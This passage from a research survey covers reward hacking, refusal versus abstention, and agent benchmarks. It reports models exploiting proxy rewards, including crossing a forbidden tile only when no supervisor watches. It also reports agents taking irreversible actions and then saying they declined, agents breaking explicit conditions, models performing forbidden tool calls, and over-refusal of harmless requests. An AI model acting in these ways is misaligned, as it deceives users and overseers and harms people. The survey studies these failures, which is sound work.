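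The methods so far make the agent cautious about what will happen. Another approach treats the proxy reward itself as uncertain. For example, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a designer rewards a garden robot for choosing paths over grass, and never thinks about wet cement. Many possible true rewards fit that choice, and under them crossing cement could be anything from harmless to disastrous. A risk-averse robot would avoid the cement, although the written reward gives it no reason to. This protects against omissions, but it is less useful if the written reward already produced an exploit in the garden. The method assumes that the reward led to good behaviour there, so the robot would tend to infer that the designer wanted the exploit.

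Another option is an *ensemble of reward models*, such as the 2,000 networks used by Mohammedalamen and colleagues. The rewards in their training data were correct, so they showed that the ensemble protects against unfamiliar pictures, but not that it protects against a wrong reward. If they had labelled every seven as a one, all 2,000 networks would have learned the error, and the agent would have misnamed sevens without asking for help.

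The same problem arises with human judgements. Suppose that most people who rate a language model's answers prefer a confident tone, even when the answer is wrong. Five reward models trained on separate subsets of these ratings will all learn to reward confidence. Their disagreement reflects where ratings are scarce or inconsistent, not a bias that the raters share.

Karwowski and colleagues ask the designer for a limit on how wrong the proxy could be, so their method doesn't need disagreement. They represent a reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, and a policy by how often it takes each of those actions. They can then measure the difference between two rewards as an angle. If the angle is zero, the two rewards produce the same ranking of all policies.

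Training first changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as never taking some action, and training has to continue along that limit. The new direction may lower the true reward even though the proxy still rises.

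Their remedy is to stop training at a calculated point:

1. Choose an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward.
2. At each stage, divide the increase in the proxy by the size of the change in the policy.
3. Stop when the result falls below sin θ times the size of the proxy reward.

A designer who trusts the proxy less chooses a larger θ, which stops training sooner. Training stops when the increase per unit of change has fallen to about 17% of the size of the proxy for θ = 10 degrees, 50% for θ = 30 degrees, and 87% for θ = 60 degrees.

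The procedure prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses this reward because it stops as soon as *any* candidate true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of the other candidates would have continued to rise.

Stopping training early also differs from abstaining. The training starts from a policy that chooses at random, so an agent whose training stops early still acts partly at random. In a dangerous environment, a designer would want to start from a safe policy.

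The guarantee depends entirely on θ. If the designer sets it too low, the result can be as bad as training without early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by comparing the proxy with an expensive but more accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement. The first method would fail if the data shared a bias, because a million ratings with the same bias would still produce a small estimate. Comparing the proxy with expert judgement could expose the bias if the experts don't share it.

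### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines uncertainty about value with disagreement about the reward. The agent has five value estimates and receives reward scores from three simulated annotators. At the default settings, it scores each action as

average value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ),

where σₘ is the spread of the value estimates and σₕ is the spread of the annotators' scores. An action with an average value of 6 and no uncertainty keeps its 6, while one with σₘ = 1 and σₕ = 1 scores only 2.

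The main tests used grids in which reaching a goal earned 10, each step cost 0.1, and entering a trap earned 4 points of proxy reward but lowered the true reward. In the smallest grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Agent | Trap visits per run |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Measures value uncertainty but doesn't use it | 14.8 |
| Measures both uncertainties but doesn't use them | 13.5 |
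| Discounts by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounts by value uncertainty only | 4 |
| Discounts by both | 0 |

Discounting by value uncertainty alone removed most of the visits, which seems to contradict the warehouse example. Timing probably explains the difference. An agent that is cautious from the start visits the trap less, so it stays uncertain about it. Singha reports that value uncertainty usually falls as the agent becomes familiar with a place, while the annotators' disagreement about the trap remains. So the ensemble can delay an exploit, but it can't be relied on once the agent has plenty of experience.

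In the largest grid, a standard agent made about 4,290 trap visits over the last 100 runs, while the full method made 274, or 93.6% fewer. CQL, the pessimistic method from the offline experiments, made about 4,370. The agents could practise the exploit without limit in this grid, and ordinary pessimism gave no protection.

The 93.6% reduction overstates what the method can do against an unknown error, because Singha built a signal marking the traps into the annotators' scores. One annotator's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. The agent would not have received this signal if all the annotators had confidently approved of the traps. An appendix also describes the scores as centred on the true reward. If that means the designer's true reward, averaging the scores would have been enough to expose the traps.

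The agent may also have avoided the traps without reaching the goal. That would be better than entering the traps, but much worse than reaching the goal. In the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent loses in 40 steps if it never reaches the goal. In the largest grid, its average proxy return was 1.23. The 2.7 trap visits per run would have added about 11 points, and step costs would have taken away at most 8, so the total can't also include the 10 points for reaching the goal. However, the figures are not fully consistent. The proxy return of 9.1 in the smallest grid is consistent with an agent that did reach the goal, and the paper reports a gap of 3.2 between proxy and true return when its own definition gives 13.1.

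Dividing by uncertainty also causes two problems for abstention. A positive value stays positive however uncertain it is, so the agent would never prefer an abstention worth 0. A negative value rises toward zero as uncertainty grows. For example, an action with an average of −4 and a combined uncertainty of 1 scores −2, so the agent chooses it over an action that is certain to lose 3 points. Singha's proofs that uncertainty lowers the score assume a positive average value. Subtracting a penalty avoids both problems, but Singha rejects it because it can make learning unstable.

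The paper also proposes letting the agent defer when its uncertainty is large relative to the value, but doesn't report testing this rule. Like the ensemble, the rule would miss a well-practised exploit, because such an exploit has a high value and low uncertainty.

### Did training find the safer options?

Researchers have not yet combined most of these safeguards with language-model agents, but a recent experiment shows what happens without them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a 2017 collection of small grid puzzles into text. Two of the training puzzles have a hidden true reward that differs from the proxy reward.

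In the first, Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden tile. The proxy penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always does. In the second, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it can also earn proxy reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four runs. The table shows the two largest:

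| Puzzle | Model | Proxy, before | True, before | Proxy, after | True, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −50 | −56 | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −63 | −63 | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B | −24 | −23 | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −35 | −29 | about 22 | about 0 |

The models did not reliably learn to choose the safer options. In Absent Supervisor, they took the short route when nobody was watching. In Boat Race, they stepped back and forth, although completing laps would have earned a true reward of about 50. The 7B figures for Absent Supervisor describe two of three runs, because the third stalled. The 14B runs in the table ended before training had settled because the computing budget was limited, so their behaviour might have changed with more training.

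True reward rose clearly during training in the paper's figures, although the paper describes training as failing to improve it. Before training, the models mostly wandered until the step limit, and even an exploit earned more true reward than that. The trained models' behavior wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares an agent with its starting policy. The models still earned much less true reward than they could have, and the gap between proxy and true reward appeared only with training.

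The small trained models failed Boat Race partly because they didn't explore enough. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the puzzle and earned about 24 points of proxy reward, slightly more than the trained models got from the exploit. But the small models found the exploit first, and GRPO could reinforce laps only if at least one of the four runs in a group included them.

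Çağatan and Zhao found that it didn't help to give credit for individual steps instead of whole runs, tell the model to consider unexplored areas, or let it see its last ten moves instead of two. They also rewarded randomness in the model's output, but a small reward had no effect on the exploits and a large one produced incoherent text. None of these changes made the agent more cautious, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether caution would have helped.

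In Boat Race, caution would probably have made things worse. The trained models had plenty of experience of the exploit and almost none of laps, so a pessimistic agent would have valued the exploit at about 22 and laps at much less. Laps would have looked like the risky choice, as sorting did to the warehouse robot.

The agent in Absent Supervisor has even less reason for doubt, because it crosses the tile many times with no supervisor present, and each unpenalised crossing is further evidence that the short route is worth taking. It could still generalise from the penalty it receives under supervision, as the cautious driving agents of Mohammedalamen and colleagues did from collisions on the shoulder.

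## How does learned abstention differ from refusals trained with human feedback?

A trained refusal should depend on what the request is, while abstention under Chow's rule depends on how likely the agent is to succeed. An agent that weighs only payoffs and chances of success has no reason to decline a task that is forbidden but easy, such as taking the forbidden route in Absent Supervisor. Developers want language models to decline some tasks even when they are easy, so they train the models on examples marked as off limits by people or under written rules.

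### How training produces a refusal

In human feedback training, the model first learns to imitate good responses, as *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and their choices train the reward model that supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

To teach refusals, developers include requests in the training data that the model should decline. For example, raters might choose between a refusal and a set of instructions when someone asks how to make a poison. A common type of reward model gives each response a score r and predicts that raters will prefer the first response with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the function from Che and colleagues' analysis. If raters prefer the refusal 95% of the time, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points. The reward model then extends this gap to requests that nobody rated, using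 whatever features of the text correlated with the raters' choices.

Written rules can replace some of the ratings. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI first trained models to reason about written policies, then used a reward that increased with helpfulness and penalised unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity. The aim was for models to give the most helpful safe answer, even if it was partial, instead of either complying fully or refusing. The paper reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than the older o3 and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The two models differ in many other ways, but the paper also reports gains in controlled experiments.

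Refusals are often worded very similarly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72% were identical. It also reports that newer models vary their wording more and explain themselves. Like "I don't know", a stock refusal fits any prompt, so training a model to give it for one request can lead the model to give it for others.

### Two thresholds

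A refusal can also follow from a threshold, but the threshold applies to the probability that the request is forbidden, not to the model's chance of completing the task. Suppose that answering a permitted request earns 1, answering a forbidden one loses 9, and refusing earns 0. If the model estimates the probability that a request is forbidden as f, answering earns 1 − 10f on average, so the model should refuse when f is above 0.1.

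Greater skill can have opposite effects on abstention and refusal. A model that gets better at chemistry should abstain from fewer harmless chemistry questions. But its instructions for making a poison would also become more dangerous, so a reward that penalises severe harm more heavily gives it a stronger reason to refuse to provide them.

| | Abstention learned from payoffs | Refusal learned from human feedback |
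|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chance of success is below the threshold | The request appears to break a rule |
| Source of the signal | Checked answers and a set reward for abstaining | People's judgements or written policies, usually through a reward model |
| What training generalises | Features that go with failure, such as an unfamiliar topic | Features that go with forbidden requests, including their wording |
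| Typical failure | Guessing, or abstaining on nearly everything | Refusing harmless requests, or carrying out forbidden ones in an unfamiliar format |
| Response to a changed payoff for success or error | Changes after retraining, but often hardly at all if only the prompt changes | Should stay the same unless the judgements or policies change |

Ravikumar (2026) draws the same distinction in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. A model abstains for lack of knowledge when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, and refuses for safety when a policy rules out the natural answer. Ravikumar wants capability tests to credit only the first, because refusing a dangerous question shows nothing about the model's knowledge. The argument rests on other people's results, not a new experiment. Ravikumar also conjectures that training for honesty helps mainly when a model can recognise its own uncertainty,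 and does little when the model is confidently wrong.

### When refusing earns too much

The reward model is a proxy, so it can reward refusals too highly, just as a designer can set the reward for "I don't know" too high. Suppose it has learned to associate violent words with forbidden requests, and it treats "How do I kill a frozen program?" as 15% likely to be forbidden. With the reward values above, the language model refuses, although the request is harmless.

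Refusing a harmless request is sometimes correct. If 100 requests look identical to the model and 15 of them are forbidden, answering them all earns 85 points for the harmless ones and loses 135 for the forbidden ones, at a penalty of 9 each. Under these payoffs the model should refuse them all, even though 85 are harmless. Anyone who calls this over-refusal has to show either that the model could have told the requests apart or that the penalty is too high.

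The usual tests measure avoidable errors, in which a model refuses a harmless request that sounds sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 such prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, and counts both open and indirect refusals. Recent models appear to do well on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, including 5,914 harmless ones, and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated. This suggests that alarming words alone now seldom trigger a refusal. It also means that the older tests no longer show much difference between models.

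*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research and argues that raw refusal rates rank the models in the wrong order. A model may refuse rarely because it judges requests well or because it refuses almost nothing. To distinguish the two, the benchmark adds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. An abstention rate is ambiguous in a similar way, so it needs to be read alongside how often the agent attempts tasks it can do.

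### What feedback does to admitted ignorance

Raters also judge answers to harmless questions, and their judgements affect how much reward a model gets for saying "I don't know". *The Polite Liar* argues that raters mark down admissions of uncertainty and prefer complete, fluent answers, so training teaches models to sound knowledgeable.

Measurements of reward models support part of this argument. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score a correct answer above an incorrect one. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. They also scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when stated with doubt. A correction to the reward models reduced both biases, so the biases aren't an unavoidable result of learning from preferences.

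Human feedback can also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rating scale from 1 to 5 on which a confidently wrong answer gets 1 and "I don't know" gets 3. If a confident right answer gets 5, a model that maximises the rating should abstain when its chance of being right is below (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, the same threshold as in TruthRL. Human feedback can therefore teach the same behaviour as payoff-based abstention, so the contrast in the table applies to refusals, not to everything that feedback teaches.

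The evidence is mixed on whether a biased reward model makes the trained model overconfident. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. During that stage, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The gap grew in all four models.

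The models seem to have kept most of their information about which answers were likely to be right. When Moon rescaled each model's confidence with a single fitted number, most of the difference between the stages disappeared. But a model that applies a fixed threshold to its raw confidence would still be affected. If the threshold is 75%, a model that reports 79% confidence but is right 70% of the time will answer when it should abstain.

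*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found no such harm from human feedback training alone. The calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 0.26 before training and 0.25 after. The model became overconfident, and wrong more often, only when the researchers added a strong penalty for long answers. They attribute this to the penalty blocking one way of getting a high score from the reward model, so that training exploited another.

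These results are compatible because the models, training methods and measures all differ. Moon's comparison is also observational, because each stage used different data as well as a different method. Together, the results cast doubt on the claim that human feedback always damages calibration.

The algorithm may matter as much as the feedback. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with GRPO or PPO, an older policy-gradient method, makes models overconfident because it concentrates probability on whatever earns slightly more reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested both algorithms on artificial data with known probabilities. GRPO produced extreme predictions, with a calibration error of 0.24, but PPO's error was below 0.01. GRPO was also well calibrated without its division by the spread of rewards. Che and colleagues showed that the same division distorts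 the abstention threshold. Some of the overconfidence that people blame on human feedback could therefore come from how the algorithm scales rewards, although the *Uncalibrated Reasoning* experiment used no human feedback.

### Do models decline in one way or two?

If a model used separate internal processes to refuse forbidden requests and to decline questions about unknown facts, developers could adjust one without affecting the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this separation using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that nobody can verify, and another asks for something a policy forbids. The other two are answerable versions of those prompts.

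The researchers calculated the average shift in a model's internal signals between the answerable version of a prompt and the version it declines, separately for unknown and forbidden prompts. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in six models from three families.

Son and colleagues also report that the shared component accounts for 0.92 to 0.95 of the length of each shift. These figures follow arithmetically from the cosines, so they add no evidence, although they sound stronger. Two completely unrelated directions would score 0.71 on the same measure.

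A more informative test used simple classifiers. A classifier trained to separate forbidden prompts from permitted ones also separated unknown prompts from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknown and answerable prompts separated forbidden from permitted ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two shifts diverged sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first determines that it will decline and then determines why.

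The choice of prompts may exaggerate the overlap. Some are requests for details such as a phone number, and a model could decline to give a nonexistent person's number out of caution about privacy as well as for lack of knowledge. The researchers also kept only sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended, which leaves out borderline cases where the two grounds for declining might overlap less.

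Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, provide causal evidence. They calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests, then added or subtracted each direction inside a small Qwen model as it responded. Adding a direction in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Each direction also affected the other two kinds of prompt. A developer who strengthens refusals could therefore make the model abstain more on harmless questions, or the reverse.

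Recognising a problem seems to overlap less with safety refusal than declining to answer does. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction for recognising an impossible question was almost unrelated to the one for safety refusals, with a similarity of 0.087. The models often answered such questions anyway. One explanation that fits all three results is that models detect harm and impossibility separately but decline through partly shared mechanisms, which detecting an impossible question often fails to activate.

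The order of training also matters. When Son and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful requests before teaching them to abstain on unknown facts, the models lost much of their general ability and factual accuracy. The opposite order preserved both, which suggests that the two behaviours are not independent.

### Does a refusal carry over from words to actions?

A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in words may still carry it out. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving five open models matched versions of the same harmful request. In one version the model could only chat, and in another it had tools for tasks such as sending a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions.

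| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure isn't evidence of good judgement. Some of the gap between the versions with and without tools may come from wording, because the requests in the versions with tools also mention specific tools. A system prompt with explicit safety rules reduced the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

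Proprietary models also refuse less reliably when they have tools. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested open and proprietary models that handle both images and text, and found that access to tools raised the rate of failed refusals by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6's rate, the lowest without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. This measure differs from the one in the table, so the two effect sizes aren't comparable.

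Anthropic reported a related gap in its November 2025 study of reward hacking. After human feedback training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still showed misaligned behaviour in agentic tasks, where it carries out work instead of only replying. The study covered misaligned behaviour in general, so it supports the point about transfer but does not show how often refusals fail.

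Training a model to refuse in text sometimes also makes it refuse harmful tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on written refusals without any tool calls, then measured how often they agreed to use a tool for a harmful request. The rate fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. The same training gave inconclusive results in other models, and each result comes from a single run, so developers can't rely on text training alone to control a model's actions.

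Abstention learned from payoffs can be just as fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94%, even though its knowledge and the stated payoff were the same. However, Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention learned on one set of medical questions carried over to another. Both kinds of training seem to transfer best to situations that resemble the training data.

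### Changing the payoff

A larger penalty for errors should increase abstention without changing refusals, so varying the penalty might distinguish the two. Changing it in the prompt isn't enough, however. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, even at penalties for which abstaining on every question would have scored better.

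Moon's results show that a high abstention rate can be misleading in such a test. The prompts stated the threshold above which the model should answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". But with that instruction included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the format instruction rather than the payoff.

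Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with a penalty that varied from prompt to prompt, but its abstention followed the stated penalty only weakly. A convincing experiment should therefore train separate copies of a model, each with a different penalty.

### An experiment that could separate them

The experiment needs harmless tasks that the model often fails and forbidden tasks that it can do easily. Inventing a rule would be safer than using dangerous requests. For example, researchers could confirm that a model translates texts with a red label well, then use human feedback to teach it never to translate them.

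They would then make two copies of this model and train both on unlabelled texts only. Each copy would get 1 point for a correct translation and 0 for abstaining. An error would lose 1 point for one copy and 3 for the other, which puts their thresholds at 0.5 and 0.75.

| Task | Chance of success | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled, easy | 95% | translate | translate |
| Unlabelled, uncertain | 65% | translate | abstain |
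| Red label, easy | 95% | refuse | refuse |

The table shows what should happen if abstention follows payoffs and refusal follows the rule. With equal numbers of easy and uncertain texts in training, average success is 80%. Translating everything would gain points on average even at the higher penalty, so the main condition for abstention collapse would be absent. If collapse happened anyway, it would show up on the easy unlabelled texts.

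The labelled texts are the most informative. If the copy with the higher penalty refuses more of them, the payoff has affected how the model applies the rule, as the shared directions suggest it might. The original training should leave the refusal rate at around 80%, so that it has room to rise. The researchers should also include labelled texts that the model translates badly. If it refuses those more often than the easy ones, its supposed refusals depend partly on its chance of success.

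To test for lack of knowledge, the researchers could also teach the model the vocabulary it was missing without changing the penalties. The model should then abstain less on the uncertain texts but keep refusing the labelled ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a related control, measuring whether a model's confidence predicts abstention after accounting for question difficulty. The same analysis would show whether confidence also predicts refusals.

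Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Son and colleagues came closest. They compared both behaviours in the same models with matched prompts, but did not vary the payoff. Moon varied the stated payoff, but only on harmless factual questions.

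## Do current language-model agents know when not to act?

Current agents often act when they should stop. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 of the 17 models did so in fewer than half.

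### Why stopping is harder for an agent

A model that only answers questions sees the whole question before it decides whether to answer, and the user can ignore a wrong answer. An agent with tools may have to take several steps, some of which it can't undo, before it finds a reason to stop.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Keeping the old flight is worth 0, getting the new seat is worth 1 and having no flight is worth −5. A seat is available with probability 0.9. If the agent cancels first, the average result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If it checks for a seat first and keeps the old flight if there is none, the average is 0.9. Once it has cancelled, giving up is worth −5 instead of 0, so the agent can no longer abstain safely.

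Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, add that uncertainty accumulates because each step builds on what the agent assumed earlier. If an agent makes ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. Agents also tend not to state these assumptions, so nobody gets a chance to correct them.

Models already struggle with the simpler case of unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science. This fits the earlier finding that rewarding only right answers teaches models to stop saying "I don't know".

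### Pairs that differ in one detail

The two tasks in each of the 263 pairs use the same simulated environment, or the same combination of environments, from a set of 42. They differ in one detail of the request, the data or the tools, which gives the agent one of eight reasons to decline. The last column of the table averages the 17 models' scores.

| Reason to decline | Example | Both tasks right |
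|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | Find records that are both resolved and not resolved | 33% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to a company channel | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | Send a Slack message with only email tools | 67% |
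| Tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Emergent risk | Files in a folder to be cleared carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |

Agents can recognise the first five problems from the request and the list of tools, but discover the last three only by using the tools. This timing didn't predict which problems were hard. Agents did best when a necessary tool was missing and worst when facts or instructions contradicted each other.

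About half the tasks require the agent to change something, such as by sending an email, and the rest require only information. When the agent should decline a task that involves a change, it passes only if it avoids the critical actions and also says that it is declining or asks for clarification. A program checks the actions, and GPT-5.4 judges the final message. For information tasks, only the message counts. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero on the pairs, and one that declines at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

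Language models wrote the tasks and built the environments. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98 of them as well designed, but some of the expected answers are debatable. In one task, location records put a user at two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. Liu and colleagues call this implausible for a pedestrian and expect the agent to decline. But 42 km/h is an ordinary speed for a car, and some models reasonably answered that the user was probably in transit.

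### Skill and readiness to act

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Acted correctly | Declined correctly | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 61% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 39.7% |
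| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% | 43% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 45% | 33.0% |

The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover later releases such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model's paired score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so differences of a few points are unreliable. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Opus 4.7 scored 64.1% when the researchers ran it in a different agent program, so the 60% ceiling they report applies only to their main setup.

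Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to do tasks. Within a model, passing one task of a pair barely predicted passing the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model inclined to act on a particular pair will tend to pass the first task and fail the second, which lowers the correlation even if skill helps with both. The benchmark also checks only whether the agent took the critical actions, not how well it did the whole task.

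A further analysis separates the ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from the readiness to act. Let H be the share of should-decline tasks that the model declines, and F the share of should-act tasks that it declines. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the tasks better, and a positive c means that it leans toward acting. In terms of Chow's rule, d′ roughly reflects how good the model's information is, and c reflects where its threshold lies.

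GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are about equally good at distinguishing tasks they should decline from tasks they should do (d′ is 1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 declines less readily (c is 0.47, compared with 0.01 for Opus 4.7). These values imply that GPT-5.5 declines about 66% of the tasks it should decline and 9% of the tasks it should do, while Opus 4.7 declines about 80% of the former and 19% of the latter.

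Newer models in the Claude and Gemini families had a higher d′ than older ones, so abstention can improve as models do. DeepSeek's d′ barely changed between V3.2 and V4 Pro, from 1.27 to 1.32, while its c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. V4 Pro was about as good as V3.2 at distinguishing the tasks but more inclined to act.

An agent should require a higher chance of success before acting when an error would do more harm. Yet the models declined requests to change something about as often as requests only for information. GPT-5.4 classed 63% of their messages as refusals in the first group and 62% in the second. The two groups contain different tasks, and some changes are harmless, so this isn't a clean test of whether models are more careful when an error would be worse. But it suggests that they don't become much more careful merely because an action would change something.

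### Acting first and declining afterwards

On tasks they should have declined, the agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7%, they took the critical action without objecting. In another 17.8%, they avoided the critical action but didn't tell the user they had stopped. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the user doesn't learn what went wrong. Counting them as successes would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's paired score to about 75%, so the low scores partly reflect poor communication.

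In the remaining 2.6%, the agent took the critical action and then said it had declined. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention, which is rare but dangerous because the user believes nothing has happened. GPT-5.1 did it in about 10% of the runs where it should have left something unchanged. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

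Sometimes the environment prevented the harm. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 from a personal bank account and failed only because the simulated account held $4,825. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted these runs as safe.

Another task told the agent not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller's identity, but the tool was broken. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and declined to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Opus 4.7 never tried it and instead checked the traveller's identity with a different tool, then cancelled. This may have served the instruction's purpose, but it broke the explicit condition.

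For the three problems that appear only during a task, the researchers also checked what the agent had seen. In 74% of the failures, the reason to stop had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent continued. In 23%, the agent never uncovered the reason, and in 3% it acted too early to have seen it. Most of these failures therefore weren't due to missing information, though the model may have overlooked the relevant line in a long output.

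### Telling agents that they may quit

An agent might keep going because nobody has told it that stopping is acceptable. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates the tools and tries to create difficult situations. The requests are harmless but leave out important details.

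The researchers compared three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out harm from any available action. The person who wrote the third prompt didn't know which benchmark the researchers would use. Another language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Safety, first → third prompt | Helpfulness, first → third prompt | Quit under third prompt |
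|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the third prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely permitting the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act". In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Under the second prompt, the agent notices the ambiguity and sends the money to the first address anyway. Under the third, it stops and asks which address to use.

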